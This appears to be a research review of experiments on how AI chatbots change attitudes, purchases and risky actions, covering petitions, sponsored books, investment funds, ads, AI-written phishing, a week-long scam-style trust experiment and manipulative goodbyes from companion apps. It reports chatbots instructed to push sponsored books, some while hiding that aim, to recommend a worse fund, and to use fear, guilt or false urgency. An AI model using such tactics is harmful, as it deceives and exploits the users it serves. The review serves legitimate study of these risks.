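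Facts seem to matter less for signing a petition than for supporting it. In the first petition experiment, chatbots that used facts about the petition raised support by 0.20 SD, compared with 0.07 SD for chatbots with randomly drawn prompts. But the fact-based chatbots raised signing by 12 percentage points, compared with 13 for the others. This comparison is more convincing than the correlations because it has hundreds or thousands of people in each group, while the correlations are based on a handful of conditions.

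### Eight ways to get a signature

Something other than facts about the issue might explain who signs. In their second experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues took seven techniques from research on persuasion and gave each to a separate group of chatbots. An eighth group could mix the techniques freely.

| Strategy | What the chatbot tries to do | Effect on signing |
|---|---|---|
| All combined | Pick whichever of the other seven seem to suit the conversation | +23.7 pp |
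| Concrete plan | Settle when, where and how the person will act | +21.2 pp |
| Growing commitment | Move from shared values to a stated intention and then a pledge | +20.6 pp |
| Emotion | Arouse empathy and outrage with vivid images | Between 16.2 and 20.6 pp |
| Identity | Describe the person as someone who acts on their values | Between 16.2 and 20.6 pp |
| Anticipated regret | Get the person to imagine how they would feel if they did nothing | Between 16.2 and 20.6 pp |
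| Facts about impact | Show that individual actions have measurable results | Between 16.2 and 20.6 pp |
| Facts about the issue | Build a case from evidence and expert findings | +16.2 pp |

The four strategies in the middle must have averaged about 19 points, given an overall effect of 19.7 and groups of roughly equal size.

Giving facts about the issue was among the best strategies for changing attitudes, but it increased signing the least. The other seven strategies raised signing by about 20 points on average, 4 more than the factual one. Given the group sizes, the margin of error on that gap is at most 3.3 points, so the disadvantage is probably real but could be very small. Chatbots that used facts could still get people to act, winning about four-fifths as many extra signatures as the others. All the chatbots were instructed to get a signature, and that shared aim may have mattered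 more than the technique.

The techniques came across to participants as intended. For example, people whose chatbot used emotion reported more emotion, and those whose chatbot asked for a plan reported more planning. The conversations had different psychological effects but produced almost the same number of signatures, so the similar results don't mean that the models ignored their instructions.

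Older research on persuasion makes this less surprising. O'Keefe and Hoeken (2021), in *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness*, reviewed 1,149 studies of 30 choices that persuaders face, such as whether to tell a story and whether to stress gains or losses. The choices made small but statistically detectable differences.

Real donations show much the same. *How Much Does Persuasion Strategy Matter?* (Petrova, Sokol and State, 2026) used three LLMs to label the persuader's turns in 1,017 conversations about giving to charity. The conversations were published in 2019, before chatbots could fill the persuader's role well. The 41 techniques, sorted into 11 categories, explained very little about who gave (a pseudo-R² of about 0.015, where 0 means they explain nothing). Only guilt stood out, and donation rates were about 23 percentage points *lower* when persuaders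 used it.

However, these techniques were not randomly assigned. A persuader may appeal to guilt because the other person has already refused, in which case the appeal did not cause the refusal. The petition experiments avoid this problem because they randomly assigned a strategy to each participant.

The combined strategy's 2.5-point lead over concrete plans could easily be due to chance. With about 1,000 people per strategy, the margin of error on the difference between any two could exceed 4 points. A campaign that already has a decent chatbot would probably gain more by getting more people to talk with it than by rewriting its instructions, and Hackenburg and colleagues suspect the same.

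### Persuading opponents and mobilising supporters

Hackenburg and colleagues attribute the split between attitudes and behaviour to the two changing in different people. The chatbots raised support mainly among participants who had not supported the petition beforehand, and raised signing mainly among those who had. In the first experiment, supporters were participants who had rated their agreement above 5 out of 7.

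Suppose Maria already thinks the treatment of mother pigs is a disgrace and rates her support for the petition 7 out of 7. The chatbot can't raise her rating, but she has never signed anything on the issue, and after ten minutes of talking about it she signs. Her neighbour Tom starts at 2. The chatbot tells him several things he didn't know about pig farming, and he moves to 4, which is a large change but not enough to make him sign. Whether a study finds an effect on Maria or on Tom therefore depends on whether it measures signatures or attitudes.

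This could produce a correlation near zero even if attitudes matter a great deal to what people do. Suppose half the participants are like Maria and half are like Tom. One chatbot raises every Tom's support by a point and has no effect on the Marias, so average support rises by half a point and nobody signs. Another changes nobody's opinion but gets three in ten Marias to sign, which raises the signing rate by 15 percentage points. The chatbot with the larger effect on support had the smaller effect on signing, even though only people who strongly supported the petition signed it.

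As Maria's rating suggests, supporters may have become keener without it showing on a scale that ends at 7. The researchers checked for this *ceiling effect* and concluded that it did not explain the split. But they describe these analyses as exploratory, meaning that the comparison of supporters with everyone else was not among the main tests. The comparison needs repeating in an experiment designed around it, ideally with a harder task than signing a petition.

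If the split holds up, most of the extra signatures came from people who already agreed with the cause before talking to the chatbot. That makes them weak evidence that AI can turn people against their own views, but better evidence that it can mobilise supporters, which is often what a campaign needs. For Maria's food bank charity, the most useful people to talk to would be those who already approve of food banks but have never given. An attitude survey would show almost no effect on them, even if they went on to donate a lot.

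## Can AI change what people buy or where they put their money?

A shop often has an easier task than the chatbots in the petition experiments, which had to get people to do something they had not planned to do. Someone already looking for a novel or a savings plan will probably choose one, so the seller only needs to influence which. In paid experiments, chatbots have steered people very effectively from one product to another. In real shops, AI has had much less effect on whether people buy anything, except where it answered questions that nobody was answering before.

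### Steering readers towards sponsored books

Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, built an online bookshop with 5,495 real Kindle titles at an average price of $7.40. They recruited 2,012 Americans who regularly read eBooks and asked each to choose one book, which they would receive after the study. The software randomly chose a fifth of the books to be "sponsored", so the sponsored books were on average no better or worse than the rest.

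About 400 people used an ordinary search page with two sponsored books at the top of every ten results. The others talked with a chatbot running on one of five leading models, such as GPT-5.2 or Claude Opus 4.5. For some of them, the chatbot put sponsored books first but described every book neutrally. For the rest, it had instructions to persuade them to pick a sponsored book. One group of these people saw a warning and "Sponsored" labels on the screen, a second had a chatbot that was also told to hide what it was doing, and a third had neither.

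| What people used | Chose a sponsored book | Score for spotting the promotion |
|---|---|---|
| Search page | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Neutral chatbot | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Persuasive chatbot | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Persuasive chatbot with a warning and labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Persuasive chatbot that hid its aim | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Someone who chose at random would have picked a sponsored book 20% of the time. Replacing the search page with a neutral chatbot did not significantly change how often people picked one, so people did not follow the chatbot's ordering just because it was a chatbot. Instructing the chatbot to persuade raised the share who picked a sponsored book by another 34 percentage points. The five models were about equally persuasive.

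The persuasive chatbots wrote on average 67 more words about a sponsored book than about an unsponsored one, and they linked sponsored books to the reader's tastes far more often. They also attached warnings to the other books or described them flatly. Conversations with more of these warnings and flat descriptions were the most likely to end in a sponsored choice. This is only a correlation, because the chatbots chose their tactics in response to what people said, and for the same reason the experiment does not show how much the appeals to personal taste contributed.

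Before the study ended, participants could swap their book for $1 in cash. Between 30% and 39% of each group kept the book, with no significant differences between groups, and Salvi and colleagues conclude that the chatbots had produced genuine conviction. But roughly two-thirds of people preferred $1 to a book that typically cost $7, and in a pilot nearly everyone took the cash when the offer was $2. Most participants evidently didn't care much about the book they had picked, and people are easy to steer when they care little about a choice. The groups were also small enough that the study could have missed a six-percentage-point difference in the share who kept their book.

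The researchers then revealed which books were sponsored and offered the swap again. The share who kept their book fell by about 5 points in each group that had talked with a persuasive chatbot, which means that about one in seven of those who had wanted the book no longer did. It fell by only 1.2 points among people who had used the search page. (In the end, the researchers could not deliver the eBooks and paid people the price of the book instead. They learned of the problem only after collecting the data, so it cannot have affected anyone's choice.)

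### Do labels help?

The result for labels has attracted attention because advertising rules in many places rely on them. People who had received a warning and could see which books were sponsored chose a sponsored book 55.5% of the time, 5.7 points less than people without labels. The difference was not statistically significant, and its 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of about 12 points to a rise of about 1, so labels may do nothing or may reduce the chatbot's success by as much as a fifth. The comparison is also less reliable because the people without labels took part in January and those with labels took part in February, as part of a second study. The experiment does show that labels don't bring people back to the choices they would make on a search page.

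Readers can't tell from a "sponsored" label on one book that the chatbot has described the other four unenthusiastically because of that sponsorship.

Chatbots told to hide their aim toned down their praise, and people chose the imaginary sponsor's books 20 percentage points less often than with chatbots that persuaded openly, though still nearly twice as often as with the search page. Only 14.6% said they had sensed any steering, compared with 22.3% of those whose chatbot persuaded openly. The spotting score in the table is lower because it measures what share of the books a person named were really sponsored, and counts people who noticed nothing as zero. Most of those who sensed steering could say which book the chatbot had been pushing.

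### Two funds, one of them always worse

The bookshop experiment could not show whether the influence it measured harmed readers. The sponsored books were chosen at random, so a reader who ended up with one may have enjoyed it as much as any other. Harm is hard to identify in most purchases. If a chatbot talks Maria into buying a more expensive kettle, she may like it better, and if it talks her into a risky investment that loses money, the loss may have been bad luck.

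Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026) avoided this difficulty in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* by using a *dominated option*, which leaves the buyer worse off than the alternative whatever happens and whatever the buyer's attitude to risk. Choosing it is a mistake for any buyer, so researchers can count the mistakes.

Each investor received 100 tokens in each of six periods, with 400 tokens worth £1. They first decided how many tokens, *x*, to put into an index fund every period, and the rest went into a savings account that paid no interest. Then they chose between two funds that tracked the same invented index. Fund A took 2 tokens from every payment and 9% of the final value. Fund B took 6 tokens from every payment and 3% of the final value. What an investor got back was

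(*x* − fee per payment) × (1 − final fee) × growth of the index.

Index growth is the same for both funds, so it does not affect which is better. On an investment of 50 tokens, the first two terms come to 48 × 0.91 = 43.7 for Fund A and 44 × 0.97 = 42.7 for Fund B, so A is better. On 100 tokens, they come to 89.2 and 91.2, so B is better. The better choice changes from A to B between 66 and 67 tokens, which few people would see at a glance.

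The chatbot ran on GPT-5 mini, a small model. It had information on how much the person was investing and what the funds charged, and the researchers had instructed it to promote one randomly chosen fund. Three hundred investors got no advice, 600 used each version of the chatbot, 600 had another participant as their adviser, and 200 had a participant who worked as a financial adviser.

| Source of advice | Chose the better fund when the adviser promoted it | Chose the better fund when the adviser promoted the worse one |
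|---|---|---|
| Chatbot with no stated owner | 87.2% | 34.4% |
| Chatbot provided by the investor's bank | 90.0% | 35.2% |
| Ordinary participant on commission | 80.1% | 48.8% |
| Professional adviser on commission | 82.2% | 38.4% |

Without advice, 63.7% of investors chose the better fund. The chatbot with no stated owner raised that share by 23.6 percentage points when it promoted the better fund and cut it by 29.3 points when it promoted the worse one. Most investors sent it only one or two messages, so this kind of persuasion doesn't require a ten-minute conversation.

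### The bank's interest and the human advisers

Greubel and colleagues expected people to be warier of a chatbot from their bank. Another participant played the bank and earned £2.50 if the investor chose the fund the chatbot promoted. Investors knew this but were no less likely to follow the chatbot. When the chatbot promoted the worse fund, the margin of error on this comparison was about 8 points, so a small effect is possible.

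The disclosure gave investors a reason for suspicion, but it didn't identify which fund earned the bank its bonus, so they couldn't tell which one to be wary of. In the bookshop, the labels did identify the sponsored products, and most people chose them anyway. Disclosure may therefore fail for more than one reason, and making it more specific might not be enough.

The ordinary participants who gave advice also stood to earn £2.50 if they succeeded. The bank's chatbot beat them by 9.9 points when promoting the better fund and by 13.6 points when promoting the worse one. The participants may have struggled to work out the fees themselves, which would make it hard to argue convincingly for either fund. The chatbots led the professionals by only 6.4 points for the better fund and 3.6 points for the worse one, and neither difference is statistically significant at the 5% level. A larger sample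 might show that the chatbots are better than professionals or that they are equally good.

The chatbot and the human advisers mostly made the same argument, about fees. To find out why the chatbot's version worked better, Greubel and colleagues had GPT-5 mini rate how persuasive each conversation was. It rated the chatbot's conversations higher, and this difference accounted for most of the chatbot's lead in one analysis but only about half in another. GPT-5 mini had also written the chatbot's advice, so its ratings may partly reflect a bias towards its own style.

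The misleading chatbot did most damage among people who invested 67 tokens or more. Without advice, 87.7% of them chose correctly, but fewer than half did when the chatbot promoted the worse fund. Greubel and colleagues take this as a reason to doubt that financial literacy protects people. However, many of these investors may have been right by luck. Of the people for whom Fund B was the wrong choice, 72% picked it when they had no advice, probably because 3% looks cheaper than 9%. Someone who chooses a fund by a rule of thumb has little reason to reject a confident argument for the other one. The result doesn't show how an investor who had calculated which fund was better would respond.

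The mistakes also cost people little. The index rose by 18% per period on average, so someone who invested all 100 tokens and chose the wrong fund lost about 22 tokens, or 6 pence. The most anyone could expect to lose was about 9 pence. Understandably, people trusted the chatbot instead of doing the calculation. With a pension at stake, some of them would check the figures or ask somebody else. But the fees on real funds often differ by only a fraction of a percentage point a year, which is easier to overlook than the fees here and can cost a great deal over thirty years.

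### A sales chatbot in a real shop

In both experiments everyone had to choose something, and nobody spent their own money. In *Generative AI and Sales Productivity*, Fang, Yuan and colleagues (2025) observed what shoppers actually spent in seven randomised field experiments on a large international shopping platform between September 2023 and June 2024. Two of the researchers were consultants to the company and a third worked for it.

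The largest effect came from a chatbot that answered customers' questions before they bought. The experiment covered 44,614 people who had asked for help with a product. A third got the platform's usual automatic message saying no help was available, and the rest got the chatbot. The chatbot raised the share who bought something from about 6.0% to 7.3%, and raised average spending by 16.3%, or 27 cents per person. Buyers who got the chatbot spent no more than buyers who didn't.

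That 16.3% is the effect of getting an answer rather than none. In further experiments, the chatbot on its own did about as well as human staff. A chatbot that could pass difficult questions to a person raised spending by 11.5% compared with staff working alone, though the result was only marginally significant.

The chatbot adapted to each customer's question, but the platform did not let the researchers read the conversations, so they cannot tell whether it talked people into buying or simply answered practical questions, such as whether a charger would fit. Customers did not return more goods or leave worse reviews, which suggests that the chatbot did not push them into purchases they regretted. Returns are an imperfect measure, though, because customers may not bother to send a cheap item back across a border.

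The platform's other experiments suggest that AI helps most where it supplies something that was missing. AI-written product descriptions raised spending by 2.1%, but nearly half of the platform's own products had little or no description before. AI-written titles for Google adverts replaced titles that sellers had already written, and they brought no gain and, if anything, fewer clicks. Neither the descriptions nor the titles were tailored to individuals.

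Customers' willingness to buy from a chatbot may also depend on whether they know it is one. *Selling in the Wild* (2026), a paper about an AI sales agent, reports that in a 2019 field experiment on loan renewals by Luo and colleagues, chatbots that did not identify themselves sold as well as proficient staff, but purchases fell by more than 79.7% when the chatbot revealed early on that it was a machine. Most people had not yet used a capable chatbot at that time. The participants who chose books and funds in 2026 knew they were dealing with an AI and still followed its advice, so disclosure may now reduce sales by less.

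### Adverts that win more clicks

Much more of the evidence from real markets concerns clicks. Meta, which owns Facebook, offers advertisers a tool that rewrites their text in several versions. Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning*, describe how the company used data on people's clicks to train a model for this tool. Advertisers had often tried different texts with the same picture and audience, so the researchers had many pairs of adverts that differed only in their words. They used these pairs to train one model to predict which text would get more clicks. A second model then wrote adverts, which the first model scored, and learned from the scores to write text that rated higher.

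For ten weeks in 2024, 34,849 American advertisers received either this model or an earlier one that Meta had trained to imitate good adverts. The click rate was about 3.3% with the new model and 3.1% with the earlier one, or two extra clicks per thousand views. That is a relative increase of 6.7%, with an interval from about 1% to 13%. The trial compared two AI models, so it does not show that AI writes better adverts than people do. The text was also not tailored to individuals. Advertisers with the new model used more versions of each advert, which gave Meta's software more to choose from when deciding what to show each person. Some of the extra clicks may have come from that.

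Tailored video has produced larger gains. The MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *Can Generative AI Create Low-Cost Personalized Video Ads That Engage Consumers?* (2025) describes an experiment by Anuj Kapoor and Madhav Kumar with 21,328 customers of an Indian company that sells eco-friendly products. Some customers received a WhatsApp video in which a digital copy of the brand's ambassador greeted them by name and spoke about products related to their past purchases. Their click rate was 6.5 points higher than that of customers sent a generic video, and 9.4 points higher than that of customers sent a personalised picture. The marketing team controlled the message, and AI only produced the video. Customers saw it once, so part of the effect may have been surprise at hearing someone familiar say their name.

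Even without tailoring, AI-made adverts seem to perform about as well as human-made ones. AdNews reports in *Study: AI ads match human creative* that a study commissioned by the advertising company Taboola found click rates of 0.76% for AI-made adverts and 0.65% for human-made ones, but that the two performed about equally under the researchers' strictest statistical controls. A summary from the Technical University of Munich, where some of the researchers work, adds that AI-made adverts did best when people thought a human had made them.

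In *How Persuasive Are LLMs in the Wild?*, El Fraihi, Amieur and colleagues (2026) used LLMs to write Facebook and Instagram adverts for a travel article, some for a general audience and others tailored to women, men, younger adults or older adults. Overall, the tailored adverts got no more likes, shares and comments than the general ones, and adapting the language to older adults reduced their engagement. Each version reached only 500 to 800 people, so chance could produce differences of almost 5 points and hide a modest benefit. The test also relied on Meta's A/B tool, which does not show adverts to comparable audiences.

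The wording did affect who saw the adverts. When the researchers set no target audience, men made up 63% of the people reached by an advert without text and 54% of those reached by one with text in a style meant for women. But writing an advert in a style meant for older people reduced their share of the people reached from 14% to 8%.

Asking people which advert they prefer is no substitute for a live test. In El Fraihi and colleagues' survey of 800 people, men, women and younger adults all preferred the untailored advert, but it did no better than the others when it ran. *LLM-Generated Ads* (2025) relied on what people said they would buy. Even by that measure, an AI advert matched to people high in neuroticism did not raise their intention to buy, though one matched to people high in openness did.

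### Clicks that don't become sales

Jiang and colleagues say they used clicks because purchases, which are what advertisers really want, are too rare to measure well. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 5% relative improvement, a company would need about 200,000 people in each group if 3.1% of people click, as in Meta's experiment. It would need about 4 million in each group if only 0.16% buy, as in one of the shopping platform's experiments.

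Three companies have run experiments large enough to give some idea of what people do after they click. Mercari, a Japanese marketplace for second-hand goods, emails recommendations to people who have stopped using its app. *Using item recommendations and LLMs in marketing email titles* (Jobson, Shukla and colleagues, 2025) tested these emails on more than a million users for a week. Half received a standard title that named the first item recommended to them, and half received a title that GPT-4o mini had written to fit all of their recommendations, so both titles were tailored. The AI-written titles increased clicks on items by 24%, but the overall share of users who bought something did not rise. The margin of error on buyers was about 9% in either direction, so the test could have missed a useful increase, but not one close to 24%.

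*Sustained Impact of Agentic Personalisation in Marketing* (Jeunen, Hanna and Wheeler, 2026) reports a much larger trial, with enough people to give a clear answer for one company. It followed 8.8 million inactive users of a delivery app for 11 months. The researchers work for the firm that sells the system they tested. For a random 90% of users, software chose the greeting, offer, time of day and channel to suit each person. It assembled the messages from parts that marketers had written, rather than using generative AI. In the first four months, the number of days on which people opened the app from a notification rose by 65%, while the number on which they placed an order or did something similar rose by 0.3%, give or take 0.24.

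Most of the people who tapped those notifications would presumably have opened the app anyway, or bought nothing after opening it. Days with any activity rose by only 2.8%, so a company that judged the system by taps would greatly overestimate its effect. After the marketers stopped adding new material, the gain in orders fell to 0.2%, which was no longer distinguishable from zero.

The shopping platform studied by Fang and colleagues tested AI-written phone notifications on 13.7 million people. Staff had been producing about 2,000 different messages for everyone, while the AI wrote 2.7 million, or roughly one for each person who received them. After a day, the share of people who bought something was 3% higher in relative terms, but total spending did not rise significantly. The experiment changed both who wrote the messages and how varied they were, so the AI's wording may have contributed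 as much as the tailoring to the increase in buyers.

That 3% amounts to about five extra buyers per 100,000 people, much the same as the 2017 Facebook adverts matched to personality. The true effect was probably larger, since only about 40% of the group meant to get AI messages received them. At the platform's average order of $15.52, five extra buyers bring in less than $80 before the cost of the goods. Mercari budgeted about $300 for a week of AI-written titles, or roughly $60 per 100,000 people. A shop with the same results and costs would have made little or no money from the messages.

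## Can AI scams and manipulation get people to act against their own interests?

Someone steered towards a sponsored novel may still enjoy it, but a scammer wants people to do something they would refuse if they knew what was going on. Researchers can't steal from participants, so they measure a harmless act that resembles the first step towards a loss, such as clicking a link or installing an app. In several experiments, AI got more people to take that step. The experiments provide much less evidence about how many of them would have gone on to lose anything.

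### Phishing emails written by AI

*Phishing* means sending messages disguised as legitimate ones to get passwords, money or access to a computer. *Spear phishing* is phishing tailored to the recipient. Many employers send their staff fake phishing emails as training, and researchers can use these to run field experiments, with a server recording who clicks.

The early tests were small. In *Devising and Detecting Phishing* (2023), which had 112 participants, 30–44% clicked on emails written by GPT-4, compared with 19–28% for generic emails and 69–79% for emails that people had written using a set of expert rules. AI seemed to have caught up by 2024, when results first appeared from a test with 101 participants that Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2026) describe in *Evaluating Large Language Models’ Ability to Automate Spear Phishing*. The click rate was 54% for tailored emails from human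 experts, 54% for fully automated AI emails, and 56% for AI emails that a person had helped with.

With about 25 people in each group, a 54% click rate is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 35% to 73%, so AI may have been noticeably better or worse than the experts. In a control group that received ordinary scam emails, only 12% clicked. The AI's 42-point lead over those emails is too large to be luck, but it combines the effect of tailoring with the effects of better writing and a different story.

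Heiding and Lermen (2025), in *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, worked with Reuters journalists to test AI-written emails on 108 older volunteers in California. Each volunteer received one to three emails, and 12 people (11%) clicked on a link. With a sample this size, the true rate could be anywhere from about 6% to 18%. The test had no comparison group, so it can't show whether AI-written emails work better than the ones scammers already send. It also didn't examine the effect of tailoring emails to the recipient. The volunteers knew they had joined a study about emails, which probably made them more careful than usual. The choice of email seems to have mattered a good deal, since four of the nine emails drew no clicks, according to a Reuters report reprinted by Carrier Management (2025).

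### Do personal details get more clicks?

*A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest test of tailored phishing. The researchers sent emails to 7,741 employees of the Technical University of Braunschweig in Germany, as part of its regular security training. A web search had found public information about 4,010 of them. Most of these people got an email that AI had tailored with that information, while 100 got one that a researcher had tailored by hand and 600 got one of two generic emails. The other 3,731 employees got a generic email.

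| Email | Clicks among people with public information | Clicks among people without |
|---|---|---|
| Tailored by AI | 330 of 3,177 (10.4%) | Not sent |
| Tailored by hand | 24 of 99 (24.2%) | Not sent |
| Generic, written by AI | 18 of 264 (6.8%) | 47 of 1,471 (3.2%) |
| Generic, written by hand | 14 of 283 (4.9%) | 65 of 1,635 (4.0%) |

These figures count only emails that arrived. Among people with public information, whom the researchers randomly assigned to tailored or generic emails, 10.4% clicked on the AI's tailored emails and 5.9% on the generic ones. The difference is 4.5 percentage points (95% confidence interval about 2.3 to 6.8), so tailoring came closer to doubling the click rate than to tripling it. According to the paper's abstract, tailoring by AI "almost triples" the click rate, from 3.9% to 10.0%. That comparison is less fair because most of the people behind the 3.9% had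 no public information, and they clicked on generic emails less often than other staff did.

The personal details may not explain all of that gain. The generic emails were about a password reset and a staff survey, while the tailored ones were mostly about university matters such as conferences and joint projects. Staff had already seen fake password emails in earlier training. A conference invitation with no personal details might have worked nearly as well, but the researchers didn't send one.

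The AI's emails were no more effective when it had more information about the recipient. The researchers divided people into three groups by the length of the profile the AI had written about them. 12.7% of people with short profiles and 12.1% of those with medium profiles clicked, compared with 6.3% of those with long profiles. That was hardly more than the 5.5% of similar people who clicked on a generic email.

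Czybik and colleagues suggest that the AI paraphrased more when it had more material, so the emails contained fewer concrete facts. Their measurements support this only weakly, since the emails typically reused 17% of the words in long profiles and 18% of the words in the others. Alternatively, people with long public profiles may often be senior academics who have learned to ignore the many dubious conference invitations they receive.

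The emails a researcher tailored by hand got more than twice the click rate of the AI's, although the researcher had the same information as the AI and spent only seven minutes on each. The AI models were small and ran on the team's own hardware, and a leading model would probably have done better. The university had warned staff that a phishing exercise was coming, so all the click rates may be lower than in a real attack.

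A survey by Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026), in *Engineered Persuasion*, suggests that personal details help when they fit the recipient's work and hurt when they don't. The researchers asked 180 American workers to judge AI-written phishing emails with four levels of detail about their workplace. With each extra level, the odds that people said they would open the link rose by 28%. If 20% said they would open it at the lowest level, that implies about 34% at the highest. In explaining their answers, participants described accurate details as convincing and wrong or vague ones as suspicious. But they knew every email was fake, and they only said what they would do.

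A Utrecht University thesis, *Impact of AI Personalization on Email Clicks and Conversions*, reports a similar result in a phishing exercise at a professional services firm. AI emails tailored to the organisation got more people to complete the requested action than emails tailored to the individual.

### A click is not a loss

If Maria, the nurse, clicks on a link in an email that seems to come from her hospital, she usually hasn't lost anything yet. When the page asks for her password, she may notice the odd address and close it. If she does type in her password, the hospital's system may also require a code from her phone. If the scammer is after her savings, her bank may block the payment. An 85-year-old retired doctor who clicked in the test on older Americans told the researchers that he had nearly lost money in a real scam, but his bank had declined the transaction.

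Some phishing exercises also record what people do after they click. *Lateral Phishing With Large Language Models* (2024) describes one with 9,129 university employees, in which the security team recorded separately who opened the email, who clicked and who entered data. Emails written by GPT-4 were about as effective as those written by a communications professional. Czybik and colleagues recorded only clicks, so their trial can't show whether tailoring also gets more people to hand over a password. People who click out of curiosity about a conference might leave as soon as a login page appears.

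The click rate also matters less to some attackers than to others. An attacker trying to get into an organisation's network may need only one employee to click. If 100 employees each clicked independently at the rates seen in Braunschweig, the chance of at least one click would be above 99% with either kind of email. Tailoring would add almost nothing, and the organisation would have to rely on protections that work after a click. Tailoring makes more difference to a scammer who has to deceive each victim separately.

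Winters (2026) testified to the US Senate's committee on ageing that Americans had reported losing $21 billion to online scams in 2025, with older people accounting for more than $7.7 billion. These totals include scams that involved no AI, so they don't show how much AI has added to the losses.

### A week of friendly messages

Some scammers spend weeks or months building a friendship or romance before they mention money. During this trust-building stage, adapting to the conversation matters more than having a profile of the target. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025) reports an experiment on this stage. For seven days, 22 people exchanged text messages with two partners, without knowing that one of them was an AI. On the last day, each partner asked them to install a harmless app. The AI persuaded 46% of them (about ten people), and the human partner persuaded 18% (about four).

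Those numbers are too small to support strong conclusions. The two partners also recommended different apps, a productivity app and a puzzle game, and participants may have found the productivity app more useful. The human partners were university employees with six hours of training, who were presumably less skilled than professional scammers. Another ten people withdrew before the end. People also risk much less by installing a free app than by sending someone their savings, and nobody in the experiment asked for money.

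The researchers also interviewed people from inside scam operations. All 34 interviewed about AI said they used it in their daily work, mainly to translate, polish and draft messages. Experienced staff still took over when it was time to get the victim to pay. The experiment therefore tested the part of the scam that criminals seem closest to automating.

### Google DeepMind's manipulation study

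Akbulut and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, compared Gemini 3 Pro with one-sided information cards to measure harmful manipulation. They ran nine experiments on public policy, finance and health in Britain, the United States and India. They gave two versions of the AI the same hidden goal, but told one to use manipulative tactics and the other not to deceive people or invent facts.

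Participants gave their views on a scale from 0 to 100. Those who began on the opposite side from the AI counted as switching if they crossed the midpoint. Those who already agreed counted as strengthening their belief if they moved at least half the remaining distance to the end of the scale. In finance, participants split imaginary money between a safe fund and a risky one, and in health they chose between two invented food supplements.

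| Outcome | Cards | AI told not to deceive | AI told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Policy:** switched sides | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Agreed to sign a petition | 34% | 39% | 40% |
| Gave up part of a bonus as a donation | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| **Finance:** switched funds | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Asked to speak to a financial adviser | 17% | 19% | 20% |
| Invested part of a bonus | 52% | 60% | 62% |
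| **Health:** switched supplements | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| Asked to speak to a health adviser | 20% | 21% | 21% |
| Gave up part of a bonus to try the supplement | 10% | 10% | 11% |

The percentages for switching include only people who began on the opposite side. The AI made a statistically significant difference to two of the six behavioural outcomes, the petition and the investment. It may also have affected donations, which rose by 2.6 points, give or take 2.3, when the two versions of the AI are combined. However, that result might not remain statistically significant after correcting for the number of outcomes tested.

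Neither of the two clear effects shows that people acted against their own interests. Participants lost nothing by agreeing to sign a petition. Investing the bonus may have been sensible. The researchers told people that the money could double, stay the same or halve, and if these outcomes were equally likely, investors would gain about 17% on average. The researchers also counted any investment, whichever fund the person preferred, so talking to the AI may just have made people more confident about investing. The index-fund experiment, in which one fund was always worse, is better evidence that a chatbot can lead people into mistakes.

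Akbulut and colleagues chose mild outcomes because they considered it unethical to cause participants real harm. They note that the health AI may have done poorly because its safety training made it stick closely to the information it was given. People found it repetitive and not very knowledgeable.

### Did manipulative tactics work better?

The researchers had another AI model search the policy conversations for eight tactics, including appeals to fear or guilt, false urgency and attempts to make people doubt their own judgement. At least one tactic appeared in 30.3% of replies from the AI told to manipulate, compared with 8.8% from the other version. After talking with the AI told to manipulate, 40% of people agreed to sign the petition, compared with 39% for the other version. The margin of error on that difference is about 4 points, so manipulation may have helped a little, but signatures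 did not rise nearly in proportion to manipulative replies, which were more than three times as common.

The effects on beliefs were less consistent. In health, the AI told to manipulate was clearly better at changing which supplement people favoured, and in finance it was better at strengthening existing preferences. These differences did not carry over to what people did. They also can't be attributed to the eight tactics alone, because the other version of the AI was told to avoid deception, which could have made it less persuasive in other ways.

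In the policy conversations, people were less likely to move towards the AI's position when it had appealed to fear or guilt. They were more likely to change their beliefs when it had blamed another group or cast doubt on the people and institutions around them. As with guilt in the older charity conversations, these correlations may not be causal.

### When users say goodbye

AI companion apps offer a chatbot as a friend or romantic partner. Their makers earn money from subscriptions, extra features or advertising, so they have a reason to keep people talking. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, studied what happens when a user tries to leave a conversation.

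Researchers first had an AI pose as a user and hold 200 short chats on each of six popular chatbot apps, ending each chat by saying goodbye. Across five of the apps, 37.4% of the replies to these goodbyes were emotionally manipulative, ranging from 13.5% on Chai to 59% on PolyBuzz. The sixth, a wellness app called Flourish, produced no manipulative replies.

The researchers then tested five kinds of manipulative reply on 1,161 paid participants. Each person chatted with a companion chatbot for 15 minutes, sent a goodbye message and received either a neutral farewell or a manipulative reply. They could then leave or keep chatting for up to ten more minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read one of these exchanges and rated how likely they would be to stop using such an app.

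| Chatbot's reply to the goodbye | Average time before leaving | Messages sent | Intention to quit the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | 16 seconds | 0.2 | 46 |
| Hint that it has one more thing to say | 98 seconds | 3.6 | 43 |
| Pretending to hold the user back physically | 63 seconds | 1.6 | 74 |
| Demand for an answer | 55 seconds | 1.5 | 60 |
| Surprise that the user is leaving so soon | 43 seconds | 1.0 | 48 |
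| Plea not to be abandoned | 42 seconds | 0.9 | 70 |

All five replies kept people longer than the neutral farewell. The paper's abstract reports that manipulative farewells raised engagement "by up to 14×", which seems to refer to the number of messages. The longest average stay was about six times the control group's, a difference of 82 seconds. Curiosity explained much of the hint's effect, and enjoyment explained none. In a further experiment with 1,160 people, the hint worked equally well after five minutes of chat and after fifteen, so it did not depend on a long relationship. It also did not depend on tailoring, because everyone in a group received the same first reply.

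Some of the extra time probably came from politeness. The researchers read 250 conversations in which people had answered a manipulative reply, and in 75.4% of them the person repeated that they were leaving. Typing a polite refusal takes time, whereas the neutral farewell gave people nothing to answer. A friendly question about their evening might also have kept them for another minute, but the experiment didn't include one. Participants had said goodbye because the researchers told them to, so some may have been happy to go on talking.

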